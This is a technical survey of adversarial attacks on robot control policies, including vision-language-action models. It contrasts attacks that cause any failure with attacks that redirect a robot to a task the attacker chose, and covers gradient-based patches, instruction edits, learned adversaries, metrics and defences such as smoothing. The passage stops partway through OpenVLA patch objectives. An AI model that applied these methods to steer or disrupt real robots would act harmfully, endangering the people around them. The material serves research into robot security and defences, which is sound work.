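# Adversarial perturbation attacks on robots: causing any failure or causing a chosen behaviour

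## Robot policies, perturbations and the two distinctions

A robot policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into movements. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the policy's input designed to make the policy act wrongly. It can be a faint pattern spread over a whole camera image, a printed sticker on the table or a misspelled word in the instruction. Much of the early research on these perturbations dealt with image classifiers, where the damage is a wrong label. In a robot, a wrong output moves an arm, which changes the next image the policy receives.

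Many recent attacks target vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a vision-language model. They take camera images and a text instruction as input and output robot actions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents up to mid-August 2026, and 25 of them concern VLAs.

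These attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the policy and in whether the attacker wants to cause any failure or a particular behaviour. For example, a robot might drop a cup or carry it to the wrong person. Both outcomes fail the user, and many published figures count them the same way.

### The closed loop

A policy runs in a closed loop: each action changes the next observation, on which the next action depends. Write $s_k$ for the state of the world at step $k$ (where the arm and the objects are), $o_k$ for the observation and $\ell$ for the instruction. The policy $\pi$ outputs a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the first $m$ of them before it takes a new observation. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action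 Models*, use, one turn of the loop is

$$o_k = g(s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = F\big(s_k,\ \text{first } m \text{ actions of } \pi(o_k,\ell)\big),$$

where $g$ stands for the sensors and $F$ for the physics.

The instruction $\ell$ stays the same throughout an episode, so a doctored instruction affects every decision, as does a sticker that remains in view. The observations depend on what the robot has already done. If a perturbation pushes the gripper two centimetres to the left, the next image shows it there. A good policy may correct for that, but it may also meet a view unlike anything in its training data and go further astray. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this amplification through physical motion as what separates a robot's errors from those of software without a body. If the policy outputs actions in chunks, the robot also carries out each chunk without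 a new observation.

Accumulating error helps an attacker who wants any failure, but it mostly hinders one who wants the robot to perform a particular task. To put a bowl on a plate, for example, the robot must reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, and each step starts from wherever the last one ended. A perturbation tuned on recorded images may stop working once the robot drifts from the recorded states.

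### How a VLA produces actions

A VLA has three parts. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, a language model combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands. For a typical arm, one action is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. Decoders compute these numbers in different ways, which matters to an attacker.

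**Discrete tokens.** OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and predicts one bin after another, much as a language model predicts words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that each token needs one pass through the decoder, so a chunk of $K$ actions with $D$ numbers each needs $KD$ passes in sequence. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. The simplest kind of attack, which merely changes the predicted bin, may therefore hardly move the arm, so the attacker has to shift the prediction by many bins.

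OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the same model, uses **direct regression** instead of bins. A small network maps the language model's internal vectors to the numbers for a whole chunk at once, and training minimises the absolute difference from human demonstrations. *Pri4R* (2026) uses OpenVLA-OFT as a baseline alongside the $\pi$ series models, which use flow matching.

**Flow matching.** Here the decoder starts from a chunk of random numbers and refines it repeatedly until it becomes a usable sequence of actions. Training blends a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of *ACG* (2025) the blend is

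$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\tau = 0$ is pure noise and $\tau = 1$ the clean chunk. The network learns the direction $v$ that leads from noise towards the clean chunk, given the images and the instruction. At run time the decoder takes small steps in that direction,

$$A^{\tau+h} = A^{\tau} + h\, v(A^{\tau}, o, \ell).$$

*$\pi_0$* (2024) takes ten steps of $h = 0.1$. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) also produces chunks this way, at 50 actions per second, and *Rho* (September 2026) still pairs a vision-language backbone with a flow-matching decoder.

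With flow matching, the same image can lead to different actions depending on the starting noise, and an attacker has to compute the gradient of the final action through every refinement step. An attack written for one kind of output may not even run on another. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested existing attacks on a common benchmark, but they could test two of them only on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which use binned actions. The benchmark's third model, a variant of $\pi_0$ called $\pi_0$-FAST, also outputs tokens but encodes actions differently.

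### Where a perturbation can enter

The standard perturbation changes the whole image, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any pixel value can change. People may not notice it, but the attacker has to insert it between the camera and the policy. An adversarial patch is confined to one region of the image, where it can use any colours. This makes it visible, but the attacker can print it and leave it in the scene. A perturbation can also cover an object's surface as a texture. The robot then views it from several sides, and the object's shape bends and foreshortens it.

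The instruction is the remaining entry point. Text consists of separate characters and words that cannot be varied continuously, so a "small" perturbation here means a few edits or a short addition.

Liu and colleagues group pixels, patches and textures under one heading, perception and sensors, which appears in 29 of their 58 attack records. User instructions appear in 15. A separate heading covers signs and labels that a robot reads correctly but wrongly treats as commands. Poisoned training data alters the policy itself, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and alters only its input.

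### Access: from gradients to no contact

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the victim model's parameters and gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel and how much the output will respond, for all pixels at once. Attackers can get this access to several VLAs because their weights are public. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that most published attacks and defences use OpenVLA as their main target for this reason.

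In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim and observes only the outputs, so the attacker must find improvements to the perturbation by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on another model, often a public one, and uses it on the victim without first querying the victim.

Query attacks and transfer attacks are both called "black-box", though the attacker needs very different things for each. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who interacts with the system through input queries, and adds a "gray-box" class for partial access. A transfer attacker, who sends no queries, fits neither description well.

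Attacks also differ in when the attacker has access. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe an attacker who changes only the text of one instruction before the episode starts. To find that text, however, the attacker may first run many candidate instructions on the same frozen policy in the task environment and record the results. Physical access is separate from knowledge of the policy, since someone who knows nothing about the policy may still be able to put a sticker on the table.

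### Goals: from any failure to a chosen task

An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way. An attack with an action-level target aims to produce a particular motor command, such as "move left" or "do not move". An attack with a task-level target, or task redirection, aims to make the robot complete a different task from the one the user asked for.

Suppose the user asks the robot to put the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. Let $U$ be the set of final states in which the user's task is done and $T$ the set in which the attacker's task is done. The bowl cannot end up in both places, so $U$ and $T$ do not overlap. Redirection to an incompatible task therefore implies that the user's task fails, but failure does not imply redirection, because the bowl may end up on the floor or the arm may never reach it. An attack can make the robot fail in every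 episode without ever completing the attacker's task.

If the two tasks are compatible, a robot can do the attacker's task without failing the user's. For example, it could put the bowl on the stove as asked and also open a drawer for the attacker. Puthumanaillam and colleagues exclude such cases by counting an attack as successful only if, at the end, the attacker's task is done and the user's is not.

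Meeting an action-level target does not determine whether a robot fails its task or completes one the attacker chose. Holding an arm still for a whole episode will make it fail nearly any task, but forcing one rotation of the wrist to a set value may not, because some tasks do not depend on that rotation. Repeating one motor command, even exactly, rarely completes a task.

### The two goals as optimisation problems

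Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, $a$ the action the policy ought to produce and $a_T$ the action the attacker wants. For a single image, with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the change to any one input, the untargeted attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(\pi(o+\delta,\ell),\, a\big)$$

and the targeted attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(\pi(o+\delta,\ell),\, a_T\big).$$

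$D$ and $L$ measure the distance between actions, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. An attacker who wants to cause any failure can push the action away from the correct one in whatever direction is easiest, while an attacker who wants a chosen behaviour has to move it towards one specific action.

A toy policy makes the difference concrete. Suppose the action is a single number computed from three inputs,

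$$a = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 ,$$

and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. To raise $a$ as far as possible, the attacker raises $x_1$, lowers $x_2$ and raises $x_3$, each by the full 0.01. The shift is $0.01 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035$, and no permitted perturbation does better. With inputs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 the clean action is 0.6, so the attacker can reach anything from 0.565 to 0.635.

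The untargeted attacker chooses an end of that range. A targeted attacker can get 0.62, for instance by raising $x_1$ alone by 0.01, but no method can produce 0.7, which is outside the range.

Real policies are harder to defend because they have many more inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If each had a weight of only 0.001 in a linear policy like this one, the same limit of 0.01 per input would let an attacker shift the output by about 1.5. But real policies also have several outputs that share their inputs, which makes targeted attacks harder. If two outputs had identical weights, every perturbation would move them by the same amount, so no attacker could raise one while lowering the other.

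**Projected gradient descent** is the standard way to solve these problems when the policy is a neural network and the attacker has its gradients. The attacker starts with no perturbation or a random one, computes the loss and how it changes with each input, and shifts every input slightly in the direction that helps the attack. The attacker then clips any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit, which is the "projection", and repeats the cycle. In the toy policy the gradient of the action is (2, −1, 0.5) everywhere, so steps based on its signs lead directly to the best perturbation. In a deep network the gradient changes with every step, so the method takes many small steps and may not find the best perturbation. For a patch, the projection also removes any change outside the patch and keeps the colours within the permitted range. Text can't be changed in small steps, so attackers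 use gradients to shortlist promising word or character swaps and then test them.

**Optimisation over random views and lighting** deals with the fact that a printed patch never looks the same twice. Researchers often call it expectation over transformation. The attacker draws a random transformation $t$ at each step (a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light) and looks for a perturbation that works on average:

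$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[ L\big(\pi(t(o,\delta),\ell),\, a_T\big) \Big].$$

The patch that Wang and colleagues tested on OpenVLA, for instance, went through random shears and rotations during its optimisation.

Changing conditions hurt targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. Suppose dim light halves the effect of every perturbation on the toy policy. The untargeted attacker still moves the action in the intended direction, but by 0.0175 instead of 0.035. The targeted attacker, who needed an action of exactly 0.62, gets 0.61 and fails.

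Both formulas concern one action at one moment, whereas the attacker cares about how the episode ends. Over the whole episode, the untargeted attacker wants to maximise the probability that the final state lies outside $U$, and the redirecting attacker wants to maximise the probability that it lies inside $T$. Gradients usually cannot be computed through the physical contact between a real arm and a real bowl, so attackers optimise something they can compute step by step and then run the robot to see what happens. Until the robot has been run, a low loss on single images is weak evidence of redirection.

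### Failure rate and target completion rate

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the robot does not complete the user's task, with or without an attack. The target completion rate is the share in which it completes the attacker's task. When the two tasks are incompatible, the target completion rate cannot exceed the failure rate.

Most of the figures come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on tabletops and in kitchen scenes. Its four commonly used suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should do with them, and Long uses tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues follow the usual protocol of 50 trials per task, or 500 per suite, and count a trial as failed if the robot runs out of time.

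Robots also fail when nobody attacks them, so a failure rate under attack should be compared with a baseline rate without one. In that study, OpenVLA's baseline failure rate was 23.5% on average and 46.3% on Long. An unoptimised patch of random noise raised the average to 28.3%. Baselines vary between policies, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives 14.5% for $\pi_0$-FAST. One way to account for the baseline is to report the relative loss of successful trials. If an attack raises the failure rate from 20% to 60%, successes fall from 80% to 40%, a relative loss of 50%. A target completion rate also needs a baseline, since a robot may occasionally do the attacker's task by accident.

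In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues report the further criticism that LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so success rates above 90% may reflect memorisation. Attack results on LIBERO therefore show how a policy fails in scenes it has practically seen before.

The label to be wary of is "attack success rate". It can mean either measure, or something else:

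- Wang and colleagues report failure rates throughout, even for the attack that aims at a chosen motor command.
- *Hidden in Plain Sight* also counts failed tasks as attack successes when the attack has a target action. A separate figure, "attack precision", gives the share of steps that match the target.
- *SABER* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for task failure and has further measures for needlessly long action sequences and broken constraints.
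- *AttackVLA* splits the term into three rates, for failed tasks, for robots that stop responding and for robots that carry out the attacker's sequence of actions.
- Liu and colleagues propose to count an attack as successful at the execution stage only if the final state meets the attacker's goal. With a task as the goal, that is a target completion rate.

The same attack on the same robot can score 100% under one of these definitions and 0% under another. It is safest to look for the condition checked at the end of each trial and ignore the name of the metric.

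### How surveys divide the field

Recent surveys organise this literature differently. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* sorts attacks by timing, separating those on training from those on a finished policy, and sorts defences the same way. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first point at which the attacker corrupts something, and list twelve such points. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) arranges more than 500 papers by capability, from perception through planning to agents with memory and tools. Xing and colleagues classify weaknesses by whether they originate outside the system, inside it or in the interaction of the two. Feng and colleagues use four layers of a robot's hardware and software, with motors and sensors at the bottom and cloud services at the top. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on foundation models, codes each study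 by target, mechanism, stage, access and effect.

These schemes describe when and where an attack occurs better than what it achieves. For example, one printed patch might make an arm drop whatever it holds, while another makes it fetch an object the attacker chose. Both patches act on a trained policy through the camera and may need the same gradients, so a classification by timing or entry point puts them in the same category.

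## Earlier attacks on learned control policies: lower reward or a chosen behaviour

Before VLAs existed, researchers attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. The total reward over an episode is called the return. An attacker who wants any failure can aim for a low return, and much of the early work did this.

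### From lower scores to chosen states

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use adversarial perturbations against trained reinforcement-learning agents as they ran. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, then perturbed the frames that the agents saw. Their method takes a single gradient step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

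where $x$ is the frame, $\theta$ the policy's parameters and $y$ its output. The loss $J$ is low when the policy puts nearly all its weight on one action, the one it already prefers. No list of correct moves exists for these games, so the researchers assumed that the agent's favourite move was the right one. The perturbation pushes the agent away from that move and leaves open which other move replaces it.

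With pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations limited to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ often cut the return by half or more. Storing the frame as an 8-bit image erases a change that small. When the researchers instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one agent also lowered the scores of other agents trained for the same game, though usually by less.

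A few weeks later, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented one attack for each goal. Their "strategically-timed attack" lowers the return with fewer perturbations. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away, so the attacker waits until the agent strongly prefers one action to another:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \;\ge\; \beta .$$

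When this gap reaches the threshold $\beta$, the attacker perturbs the frame so that the agent takes the action it ranks lowest. On average, attacking a quarter of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Each perturbation targets a specific action, but the attacker's overall goal is only to make the agent lose.

Their "enchanting attack" lures the agent to a chosen state $H$ steps ahead. The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, samples again around those and repeats. It perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan. After the agent moves, the attacker plans again from the agent's new state, in case the last perturbation failed.

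For targets less than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicts poorly. The test was also fairly easy for the attacker. Lin and colleagues generated each target by playing random actions from the starting point, so the agent could reach it, and they counted a success when the final image was close enough to the target image. Most of a frame hardly changes over a few steps, so some agents might have come that close without an attack. The results compare two training algorithms but don't include an unattacked agent for comparison.

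The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two other attacks that aim to cause a chosen behaviour. One makes an agent follow the attacker's policy, and the other makes it maximise the attacker's reward. The second attack requires complete information about the agent and its environment.

### Why lowering reward does not impose a behaviour

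A robot that earns reward only for closing a window earns nothing if it freezes, waves its arm about or opens the window wider. All three outcomes are equally good for an attacker who only wants to minimise reward, so this kind of attack may not give a burglar the open window they need.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, write the problem in terms of an adversary $\nu$ that replaces each true state with a false one before the victim $\pi$ sees it. Write $\pi\circ\nu$ for the way the victim then behaves. The two attackers solve

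$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\nu}\; D\big(\pi\circ\nu,\ \pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}\big),$$

where $R$ is the victim's reward, $\gamma$ a discount factor just below 1, $\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ the behaviour that the attacker wants and $D$ a measure of the difference between two policies. The victim's reward does not appear in the second problem at all. An attacker might slow a self-driving car at one crossing to cause congestion, or steer it towards a particular shop, and the car's return need not fall. Yamabe and colleagues call this a behaviour-targeted attack. It prescribes how the victim acts throughout, whereas the enchanting attack fixes only where the victim ends up.

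An attacker who wants to cause a chosen behaviour also has less information to work with. A trained policy ranks actions by how well they serve its own goal, and an attacker can reverse that ranking to find a harmful action. But as Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues point out in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the policy doesn't show which action best serves a different goal. The attacker has to get that information from another source, such as the video model in the enchanting attack or a second learned agent.

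### Attacks without the victim's parameters

An attacker without access to a victim's internals can train a copy by watching it. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They recorded 1,000 to 5,000 steps of a victim's states, actions and rewards, then used them to train an imitation that also estimated the value of each action.

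They then trained an adversary to decide when to interfere, using the copy's estimates to pick the worst action. With roughly 6 to 11 interventions per episode, the adversary reduced the victims' return by 478 to 491 points, nearly all the return from a 500-step episode. This experiment assumed that every intervention changed the victim's action, so it tests the timing of an attack more than the perturbations.

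In a separate experiment, Behzadan and Hsu computed perturbations on the copy and tested them on the original. For one type of victim, about 175 perturbations per episode changed the original's action when the copy had learned from 5,000 observations, but only about 3 when it had learned from 1,000. The goal in both experiments was to lower the return. CartPole would also be a poor place to study steering, because it has only two actions and any change of action produces the other one.

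Lee and colleagues took the other route and trained a second agent whose actions are the perturbations. Their adversary adds a number to each of the victim's motor commands and leaves its observations alone:

$$s_{t+1} = E(s_t,\ a_t + \delta_t).$$

$E$ is the environment, $a_t$ is the victim's command and $\delta_t$ is what the adversary adds to it. The adversary treats the victim as part of its surroundings and learns by trial and error. It earns reward for bringing the victim closer to the attacker's goal and loses 1 point if the victim reaches its own goal. The victim still sees the true state, so it tends to correct at the next step, and this makes the attack harder than one that falsifies observations. However, anyone who can alter motor commands already has partial control of the machine.

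Lee and colleagues attacked two simple simulated robots that drive to randomly placed goals. They counted how often each robot reached its own goals and how often it reached the attacker's, so their results distinguish disrupting a robot from steering it. When the adversary saw only the robot's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, the simpler robot reached an average of 11.1 of the attacker's goals and 0.8 of its own in 1,000-step episodes. A wheeled robot with more complicated dynamics reached 5.5 of the attacker's goals and 4.7 of its own. Adversaries that also saw the robot's sensor readings did worse, steering the simpler robot to 6.2 of the attacker's goals and the wheeled robot to 1.5. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra inputs acted as noise during training.

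### RAT and the imitation of demonstrated behaviour

A distance to a goal is easy to write down as a reward, but many behaviours are easier to recognise than to define. An attack called RAT learns the attacker's aim from human preferences. A person compares pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the one closer to what the attacker wants. In the standard model for such comparisons, a learned reward $\hat r$ predicts the choice between clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$ as

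$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t} \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_{t} \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_{t} \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)} .$$

For instance, if the rewards total 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the model's predictions fit the recorded choices.

RAT uses the learned reward to train an "intention policy", which does what the attacker would like the victim to do. This policy supplies information that the victim lacks, a suitable action for the attacker's purpose in every state. An adversary then learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match those of the intention policy. A further component changes how much weight different states receive during this training. Yamabe and colleagues object that the method needs access to the victim's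 parameters and enough computation for three separate optimisation procedures.

Their own Behavior Imitation Attack replaces the preferences with demonstrations. The attacker records the desired behaviour a few times and trains two networks. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrations from the victim's behaviour under attack. The other is the adversary, which falsifies the victim's observations and earns reward when the discriminator mistakes the victim's behaviour for a demonstration. As in Lee and colleagues' attack, the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment:

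$$\hat p(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The adversary chooses the false state $\hat s$, the victim responds with an action $a$, and the world moves to $s'$. The adversary can learn from the outcome without computing gradients through the victim. In a "no-box" version, it sees only the states, not the victim's actions.

Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, using pairs of opposite tasks such as opening and closing a window. The victim had learned one task in each pair, and the adversary tried to make it perform the other. The adversary could shift each number in the victim's state by at most 0.3 standard deviations. It learned from 20 demonstrations, but did almost as well with four.

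Under the no-box attack, victims trained to open a window earned an average of 4,036 points for closing it, compared with 947 under random noise and 4,543 for a policy trained to close it. The attack hardly worked in the other direction, where victims trained to close the window earned 557 points for opening it, compared with 322 under random noise and 4,508 for a policy trained to open it. It was also hard to make victims open a drawer or lock a door. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to how far the victim's normal behaviour is from the behaviour the attacker wants. Meta-World gives points for partial progress, so these scores do not measure how often victims completed the target task, but the separately reported success rates follow the same trend.

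An attack with full access to the victim's parameters did much worse on most tasks than the adversary trained over whole episodes. At each step, it used projected gradient descent to bring the victim's action as close as possible to the target policy's, and it scored only 1,666 points for closing the window. It often could not produce the wanted action within the permitted limit, and it did not account for later steps. The trained adversary could accept a poor match at one step if that led to a state from which the victim was easier to steer. However, the victims received short lists of numbers as input, and Yamabe and colleagues note that learned adversaries of this kind are less effective against policies that take images as input.

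### Whether protecting reward also protects behaviour

A common defence trains the victim alongside an adversary that tries to lower the victim's reward. This should also stop attackers with other goals if it makes the victim generally hard to manipulate. Yamabe and colleagues tested two versions of this adversarial training and several alternatives on the same ten tasks. The table gives the highest reward that any of six attacks achieved on the attacker's task, so lower numbers mean better protection.

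| Training of the victim | Open faucet | Pull handle | Close drawer | Mean of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,031 | 4,268 | 4,760 | 3,229 |
| Adversarial training (ATLA-PPO) | 4,383 | 532 | 4,858 | 2,849 |
| Adversarial training (PA-ATLA-PPO) | 2,358 | 512 | 4,868 | 2,453 |
| Minimising loss of reward under attack (RAD-PPO) | 4,254 | 1,086 | 4,588 | 2,349 |
| Worst-case reward plus partial smoothing (WocaR-PPO) | 3,012 | 33 | 4,867 | 1,687 |
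| Uniform smoothing (SA-PPO) | 1,763 | 10 | 4 | 765 |
| Time-discounted smoothing (TDRT-PPO) | 1,942 | 7 | 4,860 | 1,282 |

Adversarial training that teaches a policy to withstand attacks on its reward does not reliably protect it from attacks that cause a chosen behaviour. Two versions of this training were tested. The training nearly stopped the attack that made policies pull a handle, but one version left policies easier to steer into opening a faucet than policies with no defence. Averaged over the ten tasks, the two versions reduced the attacker's reward by 12% and 24%.

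Smoothing did better. It penalises the victim during training if a small change in its observation changes its action much. Yamabe and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this helps whatever the attacker wants. Let $G$ be the reward that the attacker gains by attacking and $\bar R$ an upper limit on the attacker's reward per step. Then

$$\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar R}\right)^2 \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

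where $d^t_\pi$ describes the states that the unattacked victim visits at step $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attack changes its choice of action there. The right-hand side does not mention the attacker's goal. The defender can therefore make it small without guessing what that goal is.

The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early steps more weight, so the researchers' own defence, time-discounted robust training, smooths the policy strongly at the start of an episode and less later on. Victims trained this way earned on average 28.2% more reward on their own tasks than uniformly smoothed ones. But lighter smoothing can give less protection against the attack, as it did on the drawer task. Uniform smoothing held the attacker to 4 points there but left the victim with a reward of only 2,156 on its original task. With time discounting, the victim earned 4,237, and the attacker got 4,860,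 about as much as with no defence.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats defence as a game between victim and attacker. If the attacker's gain is exactly the victim's loss, the game is zero-sum and standard methods can find the best defence. A defender who trains against loss of reward assumes the game is zero-sum, but it may not be if the attacker has a different goal.

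Training against the targeted attacker itself can help more directly, but it requires knowing the attacker's goal. Lee and colleagues took trained victims that were vulnerable and trained them further under attack. When attacked afterwards, the victims reached 6.0 of the attacker's goals per episode, down from 10.8, and 5.7 of their own, up from about 1. Without an attack, they reached 9.4 of their own goals, down from 11.5. Two other training schemes, both starting with an untrained victim, failed.

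### Diffusion policies learned from demonstrations

Many robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations, without a reward, so an attacker has no return to minimise and must target the actions instead. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) does this for diffusion policies, which produce actions by removing noise step by step, much as flow matching does. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the camera image and a noisy action sequence and predicts the noise in the sequence.

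Following the gradient back from the final actions through every denoising step took about 70 seconds per perturbation in one comparison, far too slow to use while a robot moves. Chen and colleagues attack a single noise prediction instead. They take an action sequence $\tau$, add known noise $\epsilon_k$ and measure the network's error on the perturbed image:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_k \big\| \epsilon_\theta(\tau + \epsilon_k,\, k,\, o+\delta) - \epsilon_k \big\|^2 .$$

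For an untargeted attack, $\tau$ is a good action sequence, taken from the policy itself or from its training data, and the attacker maximises the error so that the network no longer recovers good actions. Huang and colleagues similarly treated the agent's highest-ranked move as correct. For a targeted attack, $\tau$ is the sequence the attacker wants, and the attacker minimises the error to make the policy more likely to produce it. Either way, one perturbation takes less than two seconds to compute.

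Chen and colleagues ran six simulated tasks, with 50 trials per setting and a limit of 0.03 on the change to any pixel. Their action-level targeted attack aimed for the maximum value in every dimension of every action. On a task where an arm lifts a block, the policy succeeded in every trial without an attack and under random noise. With a new perturbation for every image, success fell to 62% under the untargeted attack and 2% under the targeted one, probably because a constant push in one direction carries the arm further off course than errors that vary from step to step. With one fixed perturbation for the whole episode, the untargeted attack was more effective, with success at 80% compared with 94% under the targeted attack.

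All of these figures, for both kinds of attack, are success rates on the user's task, so they do not measure how closely the arm followed the target actions.

The researchers also optimised untargeted patches covering about 5% of the image and placed them at random on the simulated table. On a task of moving a can between bins, success fell from 98% to 16% for one type of network and from 92% to 44% for another, while random-noise patches left it at 90% or above. On a task of hanging up a tool, a random-noise patch cut one policy's success from 86% to 12%, and the optimised patch lowered it only a little further, to 2%.

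## A patch against OpenVLA with untargeted and targeted objectives

Wang and colleagues optimised patches against OpenVLA for both kinds of goal, using one procedure and changing only the objective. Two objectives were designed to cause any failure, and one was designed to cause a chosen motor command. A fourth, taken from attacks on image classifiers, serves as a baseline. They released the study in 2024 and presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025.

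### Seven dimensions and 256 bins

Wang and colleagues number the seven dimensions of an OpenVLA action. Dimensions 1 to 3 move the gripper along the x-, y- and z-axes, dimensions 4 to 6 rotate it about the same axes, and dimension 7 opens or closes it.

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the model, describes how the policy predicts numbers as if they were words. For each action dimension, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data evenly into 256 bins. They then assigned these bins to the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so if the correct bin is 129, predicting 130 is penalized as much as predicting 250.

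PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a software component that reproduces this mapping, gives the exact arithmetic. It rescales each range to run from −1 to 1 and places 256 evenly spaced edges on it. This leaves 255 bins, each $2/255 \approx 0.0078$ wide. To turn a predicted value $a$ back into a real movement, it computes

$$a_{\mathrm{real}} = q_{01} + \frac{a+1}{2}\,(q_{99}-q_{01}),$$

where $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the two percentiles.

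If these percentiles are −2 cm and 3 cm for movement along the x-axis, one bin is about 0.2 mm wide. An attack that shifts every prediction into the next bin makes every token wrong, but it moves the gripper only about 0.2 mm off course per step, and the policy can correct for that using the next image.

The mapping also prevents a patch from making OpenVLA output a movement larger than the range allows, because no token represents one. A value of 0 means the middle of the range, which in this example is a movement of 0.5 cm. It means no movement only if the range is symmetric around zero.

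### The four objectives

In each case the attacker picks one or more dimensions $I$ and looks for a patch $\delta$ that minimises a loss averaged over recorded camera images $x$ with known correct actions. We write $p^i_j$ for the probability the policy assigns to bin $j$ in dimension $i$ when the patch is in the image.

The baseline, called the untargeted manipulation attack (UMA), makes the correct bin $y^i$ as unlikely as possible:

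$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UMA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I} \log p^i_{y^i}.$$

Any other bin will do, including the one next to it.

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) tries to make the error large. For each dimension, it finds the end of the range that is further from the correct value, $y^i_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and pulls the policy's average prediction towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I}\big(y^i_{\mathrm{soft}} - y^i_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)^2, \qquad y^i_{\mathrm{soft}} = \sum_j p^i_j\, b_j ,$$

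where $b_j$ is the value of bin $j$. Wang and colleagues reason that large movements are more likely to cause accidents.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) concerns only the three position dimensions and tries to send the gripper in the wrong direction. With $y$ for the correct movement and $\hat y$ for the predicted one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat y\cdot y}{\|\hat y\|\,\|y\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat y - y\|_2}\right].$$

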